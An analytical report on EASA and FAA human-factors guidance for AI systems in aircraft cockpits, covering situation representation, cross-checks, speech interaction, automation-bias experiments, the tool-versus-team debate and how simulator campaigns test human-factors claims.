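Under HF-01, the AI system should have a "situation representation", the machine's counterpart to situation awareness. EASA chose the term to avoid personifying AI. The representation combines data on the aircraft, its surroundings and the user's state, and the system uses it to predict what will happen in the near future. The applicant should ensure that the system has suitable data for every planned way of dividing the tasks and can process the data quickly enough for the user.

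Under HF-02, the system should use this representation to improve the user's own situation awareness. It can monitor far more parameters than a person can, so it has to be selective. EASA wants it to present information that suits the phase of flight, that the user has asked for, or that is relevant to the user's current task. During an approach, that might include a change in the wind at the runway but not a forecast for the cruise.

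HF-03, on shared situation awareness, is harder to interpret. The applicant should ensure that the shared picture "reflects that of the end user", and the system should be able to change its representation when the user asks. This is useful when a pilot can see something that the sensors have missed. But if the pilot mistakes one of two parallel runways for the other and the system adopts the pilot's version, it will no longer have a basis for a warning. A designer could avoid this by keeping the sensor data alongside the pilot's correction and displaying the conflict, but EASA does not ask for that.

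Under HF-27, the applicant should show in user trials that the system's representation matches the user's situation awareness. If a trial measured only agreement, a system could pass while sharing the user's mistake, so the trial would also need to compare both the representation and the user's awareness with the actual situation.

### Cross-checks and counter-proposals

Pilots already cross-check some of each other's actions, which catches errors and keeps both of them informed. HF-04 extends this practice to AI systems. Where procedures require a decision to be validated, the system should prompt the user to validate it, early enough for the user to intervene. It should also select a suitable channel, such as a visual message while the pilot is listening to the radio.

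Timing can undermine such a check. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) proposes a method for finding these problems early in design. It describes the person and the machine as each following their own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. If a system recalculates its proposed route every second, the pilot may approve a version that the system has already replaced. Freezing the proposal during the check would solve this, but the frozen route might become unsafe as traffic moves.

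HF-05 covers complex situations in normal operations, where a busy user may fixate on one solution. The system should predict where the user's actions will lead. If it has a different solution, the system should propose that solution, give reasons, and describe the outcome, such as its effect on time, workload and distance flown. For example, a controller might be slowing several aircraft one by one to fit them into a landing sequence. The system could propose a longer route for one of them and show that this takes fewer instructions.

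The controller may reject the proposal, and the system has to act on the rejection. But under HF-08 the system is also expected to "support its positions", and EASA does not say how long it may keep defending a rejected proposal. A second attempt would take up more of the controller's already limited attention. An applicant could set a limit, such as allowing the system to repeat a rejected proposal only if the traffic has changed in a way that affects that proposal.

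Under HF-06, the system should respond to an abnormal situation by identifying the problem and its root cause, proposing a solution, and telling the user the consequences. In EASA's example, a system that gives spoken clearances to aircraft should be able to determine that a transmitter has failed and that its messages are not going out. The Lion Air crews had several alerts but no such diagnosis, so they had to work out for themselves what linked the alerts.

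The system should also diagnose itself and distinguish between not working at all, working but giving inappropriate output, and working with unreliable inputs. The second case is the hardest because nothing has broken down. For example, the system needs an independent source, such as satellite navigation, to detect that it has mistaken a taxiway for a runway. The best solution may be to take the AI out of service, and the system should then tell the user which information they will lose.

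Under HF-09, the user and the system can reassign tasks during operation. A pilot could hand radio communication to the system for the rest of the flight, or ask it to do a single check when the pilot is busy. Each needs up-to-date information on what the other is handling, or a task may end up with neither.

### How could a system judge a decision "poor"?

HF-07 is perhaps the most ambitious objective. In a time-critical situation, such as a landing or an emergency, the system should detect poor decision-making by the user, alert the user and help. EASA suggests the system could recognise time pressure from the phase of flight, how fast the user is operating it, or stress in the user's voice. The system should then work out the consequences of the decision, find a better option and present it in time for the user to act on it.

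EASA accepts that a decision can be judged only by the information the user had and the goals the user had to balance. It adds that a single decision usually does not need to be perfect, because later ones can correct it. But the method it describes compares the user's decision with the best option the system can find, perhaps using data the user has not seen. That would flag every decision the system could improve on, including many reasonable ones.

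Suppose a pilot has engine trouble and turns towards the nearest airport, while the system ranks another higher because its runway is longer. The flight path alone doesn't show whether the pilot overlooked the runway length, in which case an alert would help, or smelled smoke that no sensor has detected and wants to land as soon as possible.

Professional standards would help to define "poor", but making them explicit takes work. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes the reverse task, in which people assess AI agents that control traffic. It starts from 39 objectives that the British air traffic company NATS measures in practical assessments. The researchers needed 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to select and refine the objectives for the agents, and they left communication and human factors for later. A system that judges people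 would need criteria at least as explicit and would have to apply them within seconds.

False alarms are a further difficulty, because trained crews presumably make few poor decisions. In an invented example, 20 out of 1,000 time-critical decisions are poor, and the system detects 90% of the poor ones and wrongly objects to only 5% of the good ones. It would then object correctly 18 times and wrongly 49 times.

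| | Poor decisions | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 980 |
| System raises an alert | 18 | 49 |
| System stays silent | 2 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts (about 27%) would be justified. The other 49 would be false alerts, whose effects 25.1322 already requires designers to minimise.

A wrong alert can do harm even if the pilot ignores it, because it takes up time when there is little to spare. If the pilot follows it, a bad decision replaces a good one. The two silent failures also matter, because a pilot who is used to hearing objections may take silence as agreement. HF-07 does not address acceptable rates for either kind of error.

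An applicant could make the objective more manageable by narrowing it, so that the system objects only when a decision breaks a limit that engineers and pilots have agreed in advance, such as the minimum runway length for the aircraft's weight. This system would be much easier to test, but it would be closer to a conventional alert than to the adviser that EASA describes.

### Speech and gestures

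EASA expects AI to make voice and gesture practical ways of operating equipment, and treats natural and procedural speech separately.

With natural speech, users do not have to learn a special syntax, and they can ask for clarification. But speech can be ambiguous, which can lead to errors and extra workload. The system should acknowledge what it understood the user to mean (HF-10). It should also follow the norms of conversation, such as not interrupting, unless it has an urgent message that nobody is dealing with (HF-14).

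EASA believes that natural speech can help build trust if the system performs well, but warns that a human-like voice can make users expect too much of it. Under HF-15, the system should therefore provide information on its capabilities and limits. Stroeve and colleagues report that the human-factors researcher Endsley finds it ironic that the more naturally an AI communicates, the less able people are to understand how trustworthy it is. A disclaimer may do little to correct an impression that the system's fluent speech keeps reinforcing.

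Procedural speech uses a small vocabulary and a fixed order, as pilots and controllers do on the radio. An instruction names a parameter and a value, adds a qualifier if necessary, and has a set form of acknowledgement. This makes errors easier to spot, but users have to remember the commands. Under HF-16, the syntax should be easy for users to learn and apply.

Gestures should suggest the command they trigger, and opposite commands should have opposite gestures, such as a finger pointing up for "climb" and down for "descend". Users need a way to cancel a gesture and should not have to gesture when their hands are busy. The system should ignore unintentional gestures (HF-18). This is difficult because, in EASA's example, a pilot may point upwards to show a colleague a switch on the overhead panel.

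### One misheard instruction

Suppose a controller has cleared an aircraft to descend to 11,000 feet over mountains. The pilot tells a virtual co-pilot to "take us down to eleven thousand", and the speech recognition registers "seven thousand".

EASA distinguishes between misunderstanding, where the listener does not grasp the literal content of a message, and misinterpretation, where the listener fills gaps in a way the speaker did not intend. HF-11 and HF-12 mainly concern such errors by the user. Under HF-10, the system's interpretation should be transparent enough for the user to detect the system's errors easily.

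The first chance to detect this error comes before the aircraft starts to descend. Under HF-29, the system should let the pilot validate the input, for example by displaying it or reading it back. A spoken "seven thousand" may not help much, because it sounds like the "eleven thousand" the pilot expects to hear. If the pilot looks at the display, the figure 7,000 is harder to confuse with 11,000.

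If the pilot misses it, the system can look for indirect signs, which under HF-12 include repeated requests within a short time and corrections soon after an action. Both appear only after the pilot notices that something is wrong, and by then the aircraft may already be descending towards the wrong altitude. A better safeguard would be for the system to compare the instruction with the controller's clearance, if the situation representation includes it, so that it could question the altitude before acting.

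HF-13 covers how misunderstandings are resolved. The system can ask for clarification, repeat the doubtful part with more emphasis, or add a visual or tactile cue. If the confusion is between two altitudes, for example, it could display both and ask the pilot to choose one.

If such errors keep happening, the system should be able to change from natural to procedural speech (HF-23). The pilot would then say "altitude, one one thousand", which is much harder to confuse with "seven thousand". To tell when the change is needed, the system should assess how well the dialogue is working (HF-22). One sign of trouble is that the pilot needs several attempts to complete an instruction.

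But EASA says in its discussion of HF-21 that procedural speech is not an alternative when noise or a stressed voice degrades recognition. Its guidance on HF-23 nevertheless recommends procedural speech when performance drops, without distinguishing between causes. An applicant would have to make that distinction, or the system might ask a pilot to switch to procedural speech when the problem is cockpit noise.

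When speech fails altogether, HF-21 requires another means of interaction, such as a screen or a cursor control. The system should confirm that the alternative is working and allow a return to speech when conditions improve. EASA does not consider a mute button sufficient, because information still has to reach the pilot. The system should also log the errors for later analysis.

HF-24 and HF-25 extend this switching to normal operations. The system should adapt to the task and the user's workload, for instance by displaying a message while the pilot is talking to a controller. This could cause a new kind of mode confusion if pilots cannot tell whether the system is listening for speech or waiting for a button press. EASA wants the system to propose a change first and let the user override it, which gives a busy user another prompt to deal with.

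### The errors EASA expects

EASA predicts how AI will affect each of the classical types of human error. The examples below apply these predictions to a diversion assistant.

| Type | What EASA expects with AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Users accept an output without evaluating it critically | The pilot accepts an airport whose runway is closed |
| Omission | Users believe that the AI will do a task that is theirs | Nobody tells the controller about the diversion |
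| Slip | More requests for approval create more chances for a wrong action | The pilot presses "accept" instead of "reject" |
| Lapse | Users forget to look up information because they rely on the AI | The pilot forgets to check the fuel |
| Mistake | Users misread or misapply a solution | The pilot applies advice for a dry runway to a wet one |

EASA expects errors of commission to become more likely, and slips to matter more, as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and then to 2B. The concern about slips conflicts with HF-04, because each cross-check that protects against the AI's errors also gives the user another chance to press the wrong button.

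EASA says that its rule CS 25.1302 excludes slips, but the exclusion covers only slips in manual flying. Pressing the wrong button on an AI assistant is more like the hydraulic pump example in the guidance than a slip in manual flying, so an applicant should not assume that it falls outside the binding requirements.

EASA defines omission narrowly, as confusion over who does what. Automation researchers use the word more broadly, for cases where people miss a problem because the automation did not alert them to it. This error can occur even when everyone knows who is responsible for the task.

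### What experiments on over-reliance found

The best-known experiments predate modern machine learning, but they measured two of the errors that EASA describes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Half of the students had an automated aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The researchers told this half that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

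Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% of the same events for students without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

Professional pilots also showed automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), 25 of them flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without an alert, for example by loading the wrong altitude. They missed about 55% of these failures. Every pilot who received a false engine fire message shut the engine down, although the other engine indications were normal. About two-thirds of them later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

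These results support EASA's concern about errors of commission, but they raise doubts about its expectation that the problem will grow with the AI level. The students' aid only gave advice, and the students carried out every action themselves. EASA would class that as Level 1B, and the error rate was already high. Neither experiment compared different levels of authority, so they did not test EASA's prediction, which may still be right.

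*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with crews of two. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation did not report (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission.

Under EASA's guidance on HF-27, cross-checking should remain at least as effective as before when an AI system replaces one of two people. That is a sensible minimum for catching human errors, but the crew study suggests that two people's cross-checking may be too low a standard for catching the automation's errors. The training result is also evidence against relying on a warning in the manual, because when a pilot fails to notice a problem, there is no wrong recommendation to make them suspicious.

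The percentages do not apply directly to a new cockpit assistant, because the older aids did not explain their advice or hold a conversation, and experimenters made them fail far more often than they would in service. Rarer failures might make people even less watchful. An applicant would need its own trial, with wrong advice in some scenarios and missing advice in others, because the two kinds of error have different remedies.

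EASA's objectives on error rely mostly on familiar good practice. Designers should study users' needs, keep the interface simple and consistent, and test it with a broad range of users (HF-26). The system should tolerate errors (HF-28), provide opportunities to detect them (HF-29) and tell the user about them (HF-30). These measures deal better with a mistyped altitude than with over-reliance on the system. When a pilot accepts bad advice, the input is valid and in the right format, so the system has no basis for flagging it.

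Over-reliance may also grow as skills fade. In the survey EASA published in 2025, aviation professionals worried that people's knowledge and abilities would decline if AI took over tasks. A trial of a few days would be unlikely to show such a decline.

### Workload and failures

None of the 34 objectives is devoted to workload. EASA mentions it as a cause of fixation under HF-05 and as a reason to change the means of interaction under HF-24 and HF-25. An applicant could therefore address each objective separately and still produce a system that overloads the user, because cross-checks, counter-proposals, clarifying questions and prompts to change the interface could all arrive during the same approach. The existing rule on minimum crew, 25.1523, covers total workload in the cockpit, so the applicant should test these features together.

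When a failure occurs, the system should diagnose it and tell the user how it affects the output (HF-31), propose a solution (HF-32) and help carry it out once the user has confirmed it (HF-33). Users should also be told that the system logs failures (HF-34). Some of the guidance seems to be written for an office or a control centre. For instance, the advice that users should know the expected timeline for restoring the system and have access to support is of limited use to a crew on final approach.

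An AI system that has failed may also be unable to manage its own failure. The concept paper's chapter on reducing remaining risks addresses this by suggesting that the AI's output be monitored and, if necessary, the AI be disabled and replaced by a traditional backup. It also suggests letting users switch the AI off where wrong outputs would distract them. The applicant may have to show that these protections are independent of the AI component. EASA intends them to compensate for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, so an applicant could not use them to justify an interface that pilots misread.

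### What the newer drafts keep and change

The main human-factors themes of the second issue reappear in the formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, reports that the proposal's provision on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, calls for operational explainability, shared situation awareness, dynamic task allocation and error management. The article does not mention speech or gestures, but its summary is short and could easily have left them out. It also reports that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service.

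The proposed third issue of the concept paper changes some terms. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes a part on "human-centred design" as one of four building blocks. The draft still distinguishes cooperation from collaboration, but it uses "human-AI teaming" only for Level 2B, whereas the second issue used it for both 2A and 2B. The word "team" is also disputed.

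The draft also covers large language models, but strictly limits how critical their use may be. Including them makes the objectives on natural speech more pressing, because these models can hold the kind of conversation that HF-10 to HF-15 describe. They can also give fluent, plausible answers that are wrong, and Endsley expects people to have the most trouble judging an AI when this happens.

Waller's slides showed that over-reliance is moving from ethics to human factors. The second issue already lists it first among the ways AI could lead to errors, but none of its 34 objectives mentions it or calls for the applicant to measure it. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". The experiments of the 1990s give reason to doubt that it is realistic to expect a pilot to catch an AI's rare mistakes.

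## Should AI be certified as a tool or as a team member?

EASA's guidance for Level 2B treats a pilot and an AI system as a team. The FAA thinks designers should not describe AI this way, and it objects even to the word "assistant". In its July 2024 roadmap, it tells designers to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". Neither agency's text is binding, but a company that makes a cockpit assistant for both markets has to deal with both views.

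### The FAA's case for a tool

The FAA's argument is partly about responsibility. The FAA holds that when a machine takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for the task moves to the company that designed the machine and cannot move to the AI. An AI function may control part of the flight, but its designer and maintainer are accountable for it unless the law assigns that duty to someone else. The FAA fears that describing AI in human-like language would obscure who is accountable.

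The argument is also about what pilots expect, because AI fails differently from people. If a first officer knows the weather at an airport in detail, the captain can reasonably assume that the first officer would also have noticed a closed runway. An AI system could report the same weather correctly but have no data on the runway. The FAA wants pilots to learn the system's actual modes and malfunctions, not see it as "another human with whom they can reason or negotiate". Avinash Pinto of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, similarly warned at FAA meetings with industry in July 2024 that pilots who think of AI as human-like may misjudge it when troubleshooting, according to Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot*.

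The FAA therefore states that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. It also states that AI cannot be part of crew resource management, in which crew members draw on one another's knowledge and speak up about mistakes, although AI can affect what the crew has to do. On this view, if an AI recommends the same airport that the captain chose, the captain still has not had the cross-check that a second pilot provides. The FAA also avoids writing about "trust" in AI.

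The rest of the approach is conservative. The FAA would use existing aviation requirements except where they prove inadequate. It expects its rules for aircraft equipment to be adequate for learned AI, because they specify what a system must achieve and leave the method to the designer. It does not expect its software guidance, which relies on tracing code back to requirements, to be adequate. Companies would begin with functions whose failure has minor effects, or with experimental aircraft and small drones, and move to higher-risk uses as they gain experience. EASA is less cautious and would initially accept some components whose failure could have major effects. In 2024, the FAA thought it might take three to five years to agree with other authorities on methods for highly critical learned systems.

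### What the FAA has issued since

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) extended the principle to all automation: "Automation is a tool, not a person." The FAA asked designers to avoid the words "teaming" and "assistant" because they can mislead people about what a system can do.

The FAA classifies each automated task separately. Assistive automation helps the pilot perform a task. Supervised automation performs it while the pilot monitors and can take over. Alternative automation needs no supervision while it is operating, but the pilot may have to do the task in some conditions. Autonomous automation gives the pilot no means of doing the task, so it has to handle every possible condition.

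The FAA acknowledges that traditional failure analysis does not consider the range of pilots' behaviour, and that there is not yet a method for deciding which skills pilots no longer need once a machine has taken over a task.

Policy specific to AI has come more slowly. The FAA had planned to draft a policy statement and a memo on AI in aircraft certification by the end of 2024, and to produce position papers on particular uses in early 2026. The AI entry in the FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) cites none of these documents, although entries on other subjects cite position papers. In the AI entry, the FAA only asks applicants to coordinate with its avionics software unit and warns that they may need an issue paper. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. Applicants therefore still have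 to work out most AI requirements with the FAA project by project. A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify AI with confidence, though the work behind it ended in September 2024.

Another entry in the FAA list matters more for human factors. The agency may ask any applicant, whether or not its system uses AI, to document its assumptions about how crews will recognise and respond to failures and what knowledge and skills they will have. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on untested assumptions of this kind.

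The FAA also handles some subjects from EASA's AI guidance, such as speech, as general cockpit design. *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that the FAA's draft guidance on cockpit controls covered voice commands together with touchscreens. In October, the FAA proposed special conditions for an Embraer system that automates takeoff. According to *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026), these concern the runway distance the aircraft needs, allowing for variations in the speed at which it raises its nose.

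### EASA's case for a team

On EASA's website, Franklin announced the second issue of the concept paper and called human-AI teaming a "groundbreaking concept" that needs new human-factors guidance. EASA reasons that an AI system that acts as well as advises gives the pilot the additional job of coordinating with it. Guidance written for displays and switches covers little of this coordination.

EASA's September 2026 paper describes Level 2 systems as deciding or acting automatically "under human oversight", so EASA does not mean a team of equals. It also tries to avoid personification, for example by using the term "situation representation". But it is inconsistent, because its example of a Level 2B system is a "virtual co-pilot" and it expects the pilot and the system to negotiate, which the FAA says pilots cannot do with a machine. The proposed third issue reserves "human-AI teaming" for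 Level 2B, so the dispute now covers fewer systems.

Neither agency has shown that its vocabulary makes flying safer. The FAA's claim that personification misleads pilots is plausible, but the FAA cites no experiment that tested it. People over-relied even on the plain aids in the 1990s experiments, so avoiding human-like language would not be enough to prevent over-reliance. Changing the manual may also do little if the system talks like a colleague. A company could test the FAA's claim by giving two groups of pilots the same system, with a human name and a conversational voice for only one group, and comparing how often each group accepts wrong advice.

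### What pilots, manufacturers and the UK say

Two pilots' organisations, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), published a joint position, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation*, on 12 December 2025. They argue that AI must support pilots and not replace them, and that humans must keep full control and accountability in all operations. They also call for explainable systems, "calibrated trust", and training that preserves pilots' core skills.

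Like the FAA, the pilots reject AI as a colleague, but they share EASA's interest in explanations and trust. ECA told Halldale that it cautions against rules that could appear to give AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical uses. EASA's Level 2B gives AI such authority by definition, since the pilot's authority is only partial.

The pilots' demand for both control and accountability makes sense, because it is unfair to hold pilots accountable for a system they cannot control. Under the FAA's principle, by contrast, responsibility for tasks shifts to designers as machines take over those tasks. This could protect pilots legally but reduce their role, which the associations also want to prevent.

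ECA's objection to "black box" systems is harder to apply. ECA considers a system unsuitable if people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks, no matter how well they performed or how good their explanations were.

Manufacturers use the language of both tools and team members. EASA lists two cockpit research projects whose names the FAA would presumably dislike: Collins's JARVIS, short for "Just a Rather Very Intelligent System", and Honeywell's DARWIN, short for "Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Collaboration". But a Collins engineer also co-wrote *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) with colleagues from Leonardo Helicopters and Airbus Helicopters. The paper treats machine learning as an engineering technique for building functions from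 data where conventional engineering struggles, such as perception in poor visibility. CAE, which makes flight simulators, told Halldale that EASA's proposed rules were meant to make AI systems meet safety expectations by design, not to define the technology.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses words that the FAA avoids. According to Halldale, its early paper on the subject is titled "Building Trust in AI" and refers to "high degrees of autonomy". The FAA prefers to say which tasks a machine performs, because it considers terms like "autonomous aircraft" too broad to base requirements on. The CAA's wording alone does not show that it would ask applicants for different evidence.

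### One diversion under both approaches

Suppose a passenger falls ill and an AI system recommends diverting to Lyon, then flies the aircraft there after the pilot accepts. The table compares several versions of this system. The agencies have not published a comparison of their categories, so the matches are approximate.

| Version | FAA category | EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| The system ranks airports; the pilot chooses one and flies there | Assistive | 1B |
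| The system flies the route the pilot accepted, and the pilot monitors it | Supervised | 2A |
| The system also makes some decisions itself and can exchange tasks with the pilot, who monitors it | Supervised | 2B |
| The system diverts without supervision, but the pilot can still take over | Alternative | 3A |
| The system diverts, and the pilot has no means of taking over | Autonomous | 3B |

The FAA's "supervised" category covers both of EASA's levels 2A and 2B, so the American scheme has no boundary at the point where EASA starts asking for evidence of collaboration.

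For the second version, an applicant in the United States would first divide the diversion into tasks, such as choosing the airport, planning the route and flying it. It would then have to show that the pilot can recognise unwanted behaviour in the flying task and correct it or take over, and comply with 25.1302. The applicant may have to justify its assumption about how quickly a crew would notice a wrong turn, and it would probably need an issue paper for the learned component. The FAA also wants one company to take responsibility for the whole system, including parts outside the aircraft, which here could include the service that supplies the weather reports.

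Much of this evidence would also be useful in Europe. Under EASA's draft guidance, the applicant would need further evidence that the explanation for choosing Lyon helps pilots recognise bad advice and reaches them before the aircraft turns. At Level 2B, the applicant would also have to address the human-factors objectives on shared information, reassigning tasks and disagreement.

Suppose a thunderstorm approaches Lyon during the flight. The system now ranks Geneva higher, but the pilot wants to continue to Lyon. If the system were treated as a tool, it would display the new ranking or raise an alert, and the applicant would show that pilots notice and understand it. At Level 2B, EASA would expect the system to propose Geneva, give reasons and describe the consequences. The applicant would then also have to find out whether pilots handle this exchange well, including when the system is wrong.

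EASA's approach encourages companies to build systems that disagree with the pilot, while the FAA believes such behaviour could mislead pilots about what the system is. The FAA has not published a list of tests for disagreement or reassigning tasks, so a company could win approval without them unless a specialist asks for them in an issue paper. EASA's guidance also allows an AI system to take one person's place in a cross-check, while the FAA would not count AI as part of the crew.

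The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) already covers emergency systems that choose an airport and land a small aircraft there. For designs under older versions of the small-aircraft rules, the applicant identifies requirements that assume there is a pilot and cannot be met as written, then proposes features that provide equivalent safety. This supports the FAA's view that existing procedures can accommodate much automation without the idea of a team. But if the system takes over because the only pilot has collapsed, it has nobody to coordinate with, so we learn little from this case about the problem EASA is trying to solve.

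The first AI diversion systems for airliners may largely avoid the dispute. Both agencies want to start with less critical functions, and steering an airliner is unlikely to qualify. So companies have good reason to let the AI recommend an airport and leave the flying to a conventional autopilot. The FAA could class the recommendation as assistive, and EASA could place the system at Level 1B. EASA's teaming objectives would then not apply, and the main difference between the agencies would be EASA's guidance on explanations.

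### Work on common requirements

The FAA and EASA agreed to cooperate more closely at their annual safety conference in Virginia in June 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, they plan to harmonise approval pathways for advanced technologies and integrate automated flight deck technologies faster. Their leaders will review progress regularly, and the next conference is due in Cologne in June 2027. The flight deck commitment gives the agencies a reason to agree on what evidence they will both accept, though it does not settle whether AI is a tool or a team member.

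Pham (2024), the FAA's chief adviser on AI, told an advisory committee in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* that EASA's pioneering work had helped inform the American roadmap. Pham named mutual acceptance of design approvals as the goal. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* also calls collaboration between industry and governments critical.

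Common terms would help, but they are proving hard to establish. The joint standards committee published a taxonomy of AI in aviation in December 2024, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Nine months later, the FAA wrote that aviation still had no standardised terminology for automation. The committee's main draft standard is unlikely to settle the terminology either, because it concerns engineering methods.

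In the meantime, a company could run one set of simulator trials for both authorities and include scenarios in which the pilot rejects the system's advice. It could present the results to the FAA as evidence that pilots can predict and control the system, and to EASA as evidence on disagreement between pilot and system. Using the same design for both would be harder if the system is meant to argue for its advice as a copilot would.

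## How is a human-factors claim tested, and how much can the tests prove?

A human-factors claim is a prediction about what people will do with a system, for example that crews will notice when a diversion adviser is using old weather data. The methods for testing such claims are in non-binding guidance, mainly EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28* (2023) and the FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), and not in the cockpit rule itself, 25.1302.

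### Which kind of evidence is enough?

The FAA lists five kinds of evidence and EASA lists seven, mainly because EASA separates tests by where they take place. The table combines the two lists.

| Evidence | Where it can be enough | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A part identical to one in an approved, similar cockpit | Two approved features may clash when combined |
| Design description | A simple change of layout, or a new alert that follows an accepted scheme | Does not show how crews behave |
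| Analysis on paper | Whether pilots can see the instruments from their seats | Cannot settle how pilots reason |
| Bench or mock-up | Whether pilots between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach the controls | Same |
| Test in a parked aircraft | Whether displays reflect in the windows at night | Same |
| Simulator | How crews respond to failures, traffic and weather | May differ from the real aircraft |
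| Flight test | Workload, and final confirmation of other results | Some failures are too dangerous, and conditions are hard to repeat |

EASA rules out analysis, mock-ups, bench tests and ground tests for "complex cognitive issues". Most claims about an AI adviser involve such issues because they concern how pilots judge its advice. The applicant will therefore need a simulator, and flight tests for anything the simulator cannot reproduce well.

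A statement of similarity will rarely help the first applicants. EASA gives the most credit for equipment that the same company has already certified under 25.1302. It generally gives none if the equipment is new to the company or EASA did not certify it. An applicant also cannot use a lack of reported problems in service to argue that a feature is safe.

EASA's 2023 guidance also says that a brand-new, "unknown" function may need a high level of scrutiny even if it meets none of the other criteria. This partly addresses the concern that a learned function with a simple display might receive too little attention.

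Analysis still helps evaluators decide what to test. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method for predicting what a qualified crew might do wrong or fail to do, in normal and abnormal conditions. Each predicted error can become a simulator scenario.

### How a simulator campaign works

EASA advises applicants to start testing early and repeat the tests as the design changes. It says a single exercise at the end of the project is generally not enough. Early simulators need not match the final product, as long as the applicant knows the differences and can show that they don't affect the results. The FAA distinguishes "evaluations", which can use a prototype, from "tests", which require the actual product.

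The applicant first writes down what it wants to learn from each scenario and how it expects the crew to behave. It then adds events that are likely to cause mistakes or misunderstandings, such as a system failure, a change of clearance or bad weather. A dry run checks that the scenario is realistic.

EASA does not accept results from a single crew member, because people differ too much. It says that campaigns usually use three to five "flight crew members", which could mean individual pilots, and that this total includes EASA's own crew if it takes part. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends three to five complete crews, which would be six to ten pilots in a two-pilot cockpit. It cites both EASA's guidance and a joint paper by the CATA authorities of Brazil, Canada, the EU and the US.

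GAMA wrote this industry guidance in response to the reviews of the 737 MAX. Its example ranking of participants for certification tests puts airline and other operational pilots first and the manufacturer's development test pilots last. GAMA says a test pilot who helped design the system or the scenarios should not take part. It also recommends including some pilots near the minimum permitted experience and some with more than 3,000 flight hours. Both members of a crew should come from the same operator so that they share procedures.

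If the test concerns only one pilot's behaviour, the other pilot can be a "confederate" who knows the script, helps to create the situation, and can fly with each participant in turn. Using a confederate gives the applicant more control but removes much of the natural cross-checking between two pilots, so it would be a poor way to test whether a crew catches an AI system's mistake.

Participants need enough training that the applicant cannot blame a problem on unfamiliarity. But they must not know which failures are coming, and GAMA warns that training that focuses on one alert may lead them to expect it. Pilots in a test still know that something will probably go wrong. An applicant can weaken that expectation by including uneventful flights, but it cannot reproduce how little a pilot expects a failure after many routine flights.

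There is also a limit to how many severe failures airline pilots should face in testing. GAMA notes that repeated severe failures can tire them, lower their confidence, or teach them a response that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly.

### What the observers measure

EASA wants observers to record pilots' errors, what pilots say to each other, when they hesitate, and when they use equipment in a way its designer did not intend. Observers get response times from video. After the flight, they ask neutral questions about what the pilots intended and why. EASA does not accept questionnaires alone, because pilots do not notice all their errors.

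An experimenter can measure situation awareness more directly by pausing the simulator and asking the pilot, for example, which airport the aircraft is heading for. EASA discourages interruptions unless the purpose of the test requires them, because they make the flight less realistic and may prompt the pilot to check something.

Pilots can rate their workload on a scale, and sensors can add physiological data. But EASA says applicants should not infer compliance with 25.1302 directly from workload ratings. A crew that accepts every recommendation without checking it may report a low workload.

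The authority's pilots check that the scenarios and participants are suitable, approve the data and decide whether the design complies. According to GAMA, they may also fly as participants if they did not help to develop or verify the test plan. In a campaign with only three crews, one authority crew would supply a third of the data, even though its members have flown far more aircraft types than most airline pilots.

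### What counts as a pass?

EASA sets no maximum error rate, so there is no numerical pass mark. A test campaign without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too easy. If errors occur, the design, the procedures or the training may be at fault, or the scenarios may have been unrealistically hard.

The applicant has to analyse each problem related to the design. For an error, the applicant records the consequences, who noticed it and when, how the crew recovered, and the likely cause. The applicant then decides whether to change the design, the procedures or the training, or to do nothing.

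This allows the applicant to learn from a single unexpected mistake. It also allows the applicant to explain mistakes away, especially late in a project, when a redesign is expensive. For an AI system, the applicant could reduce this risk by agreeing with the authority beforehand which results would require a redesign.

### A worked example: the diversion adviser

In this constructed example, an airliner is in cruise when a passenger becomes seriously ill. An AI adviser, the kind of system EASA gives as an example of Level 1B, ranks three airports and shows the reasons for the ranking and the age of each weather report. The pilots choose an airport and enter the route themselves.

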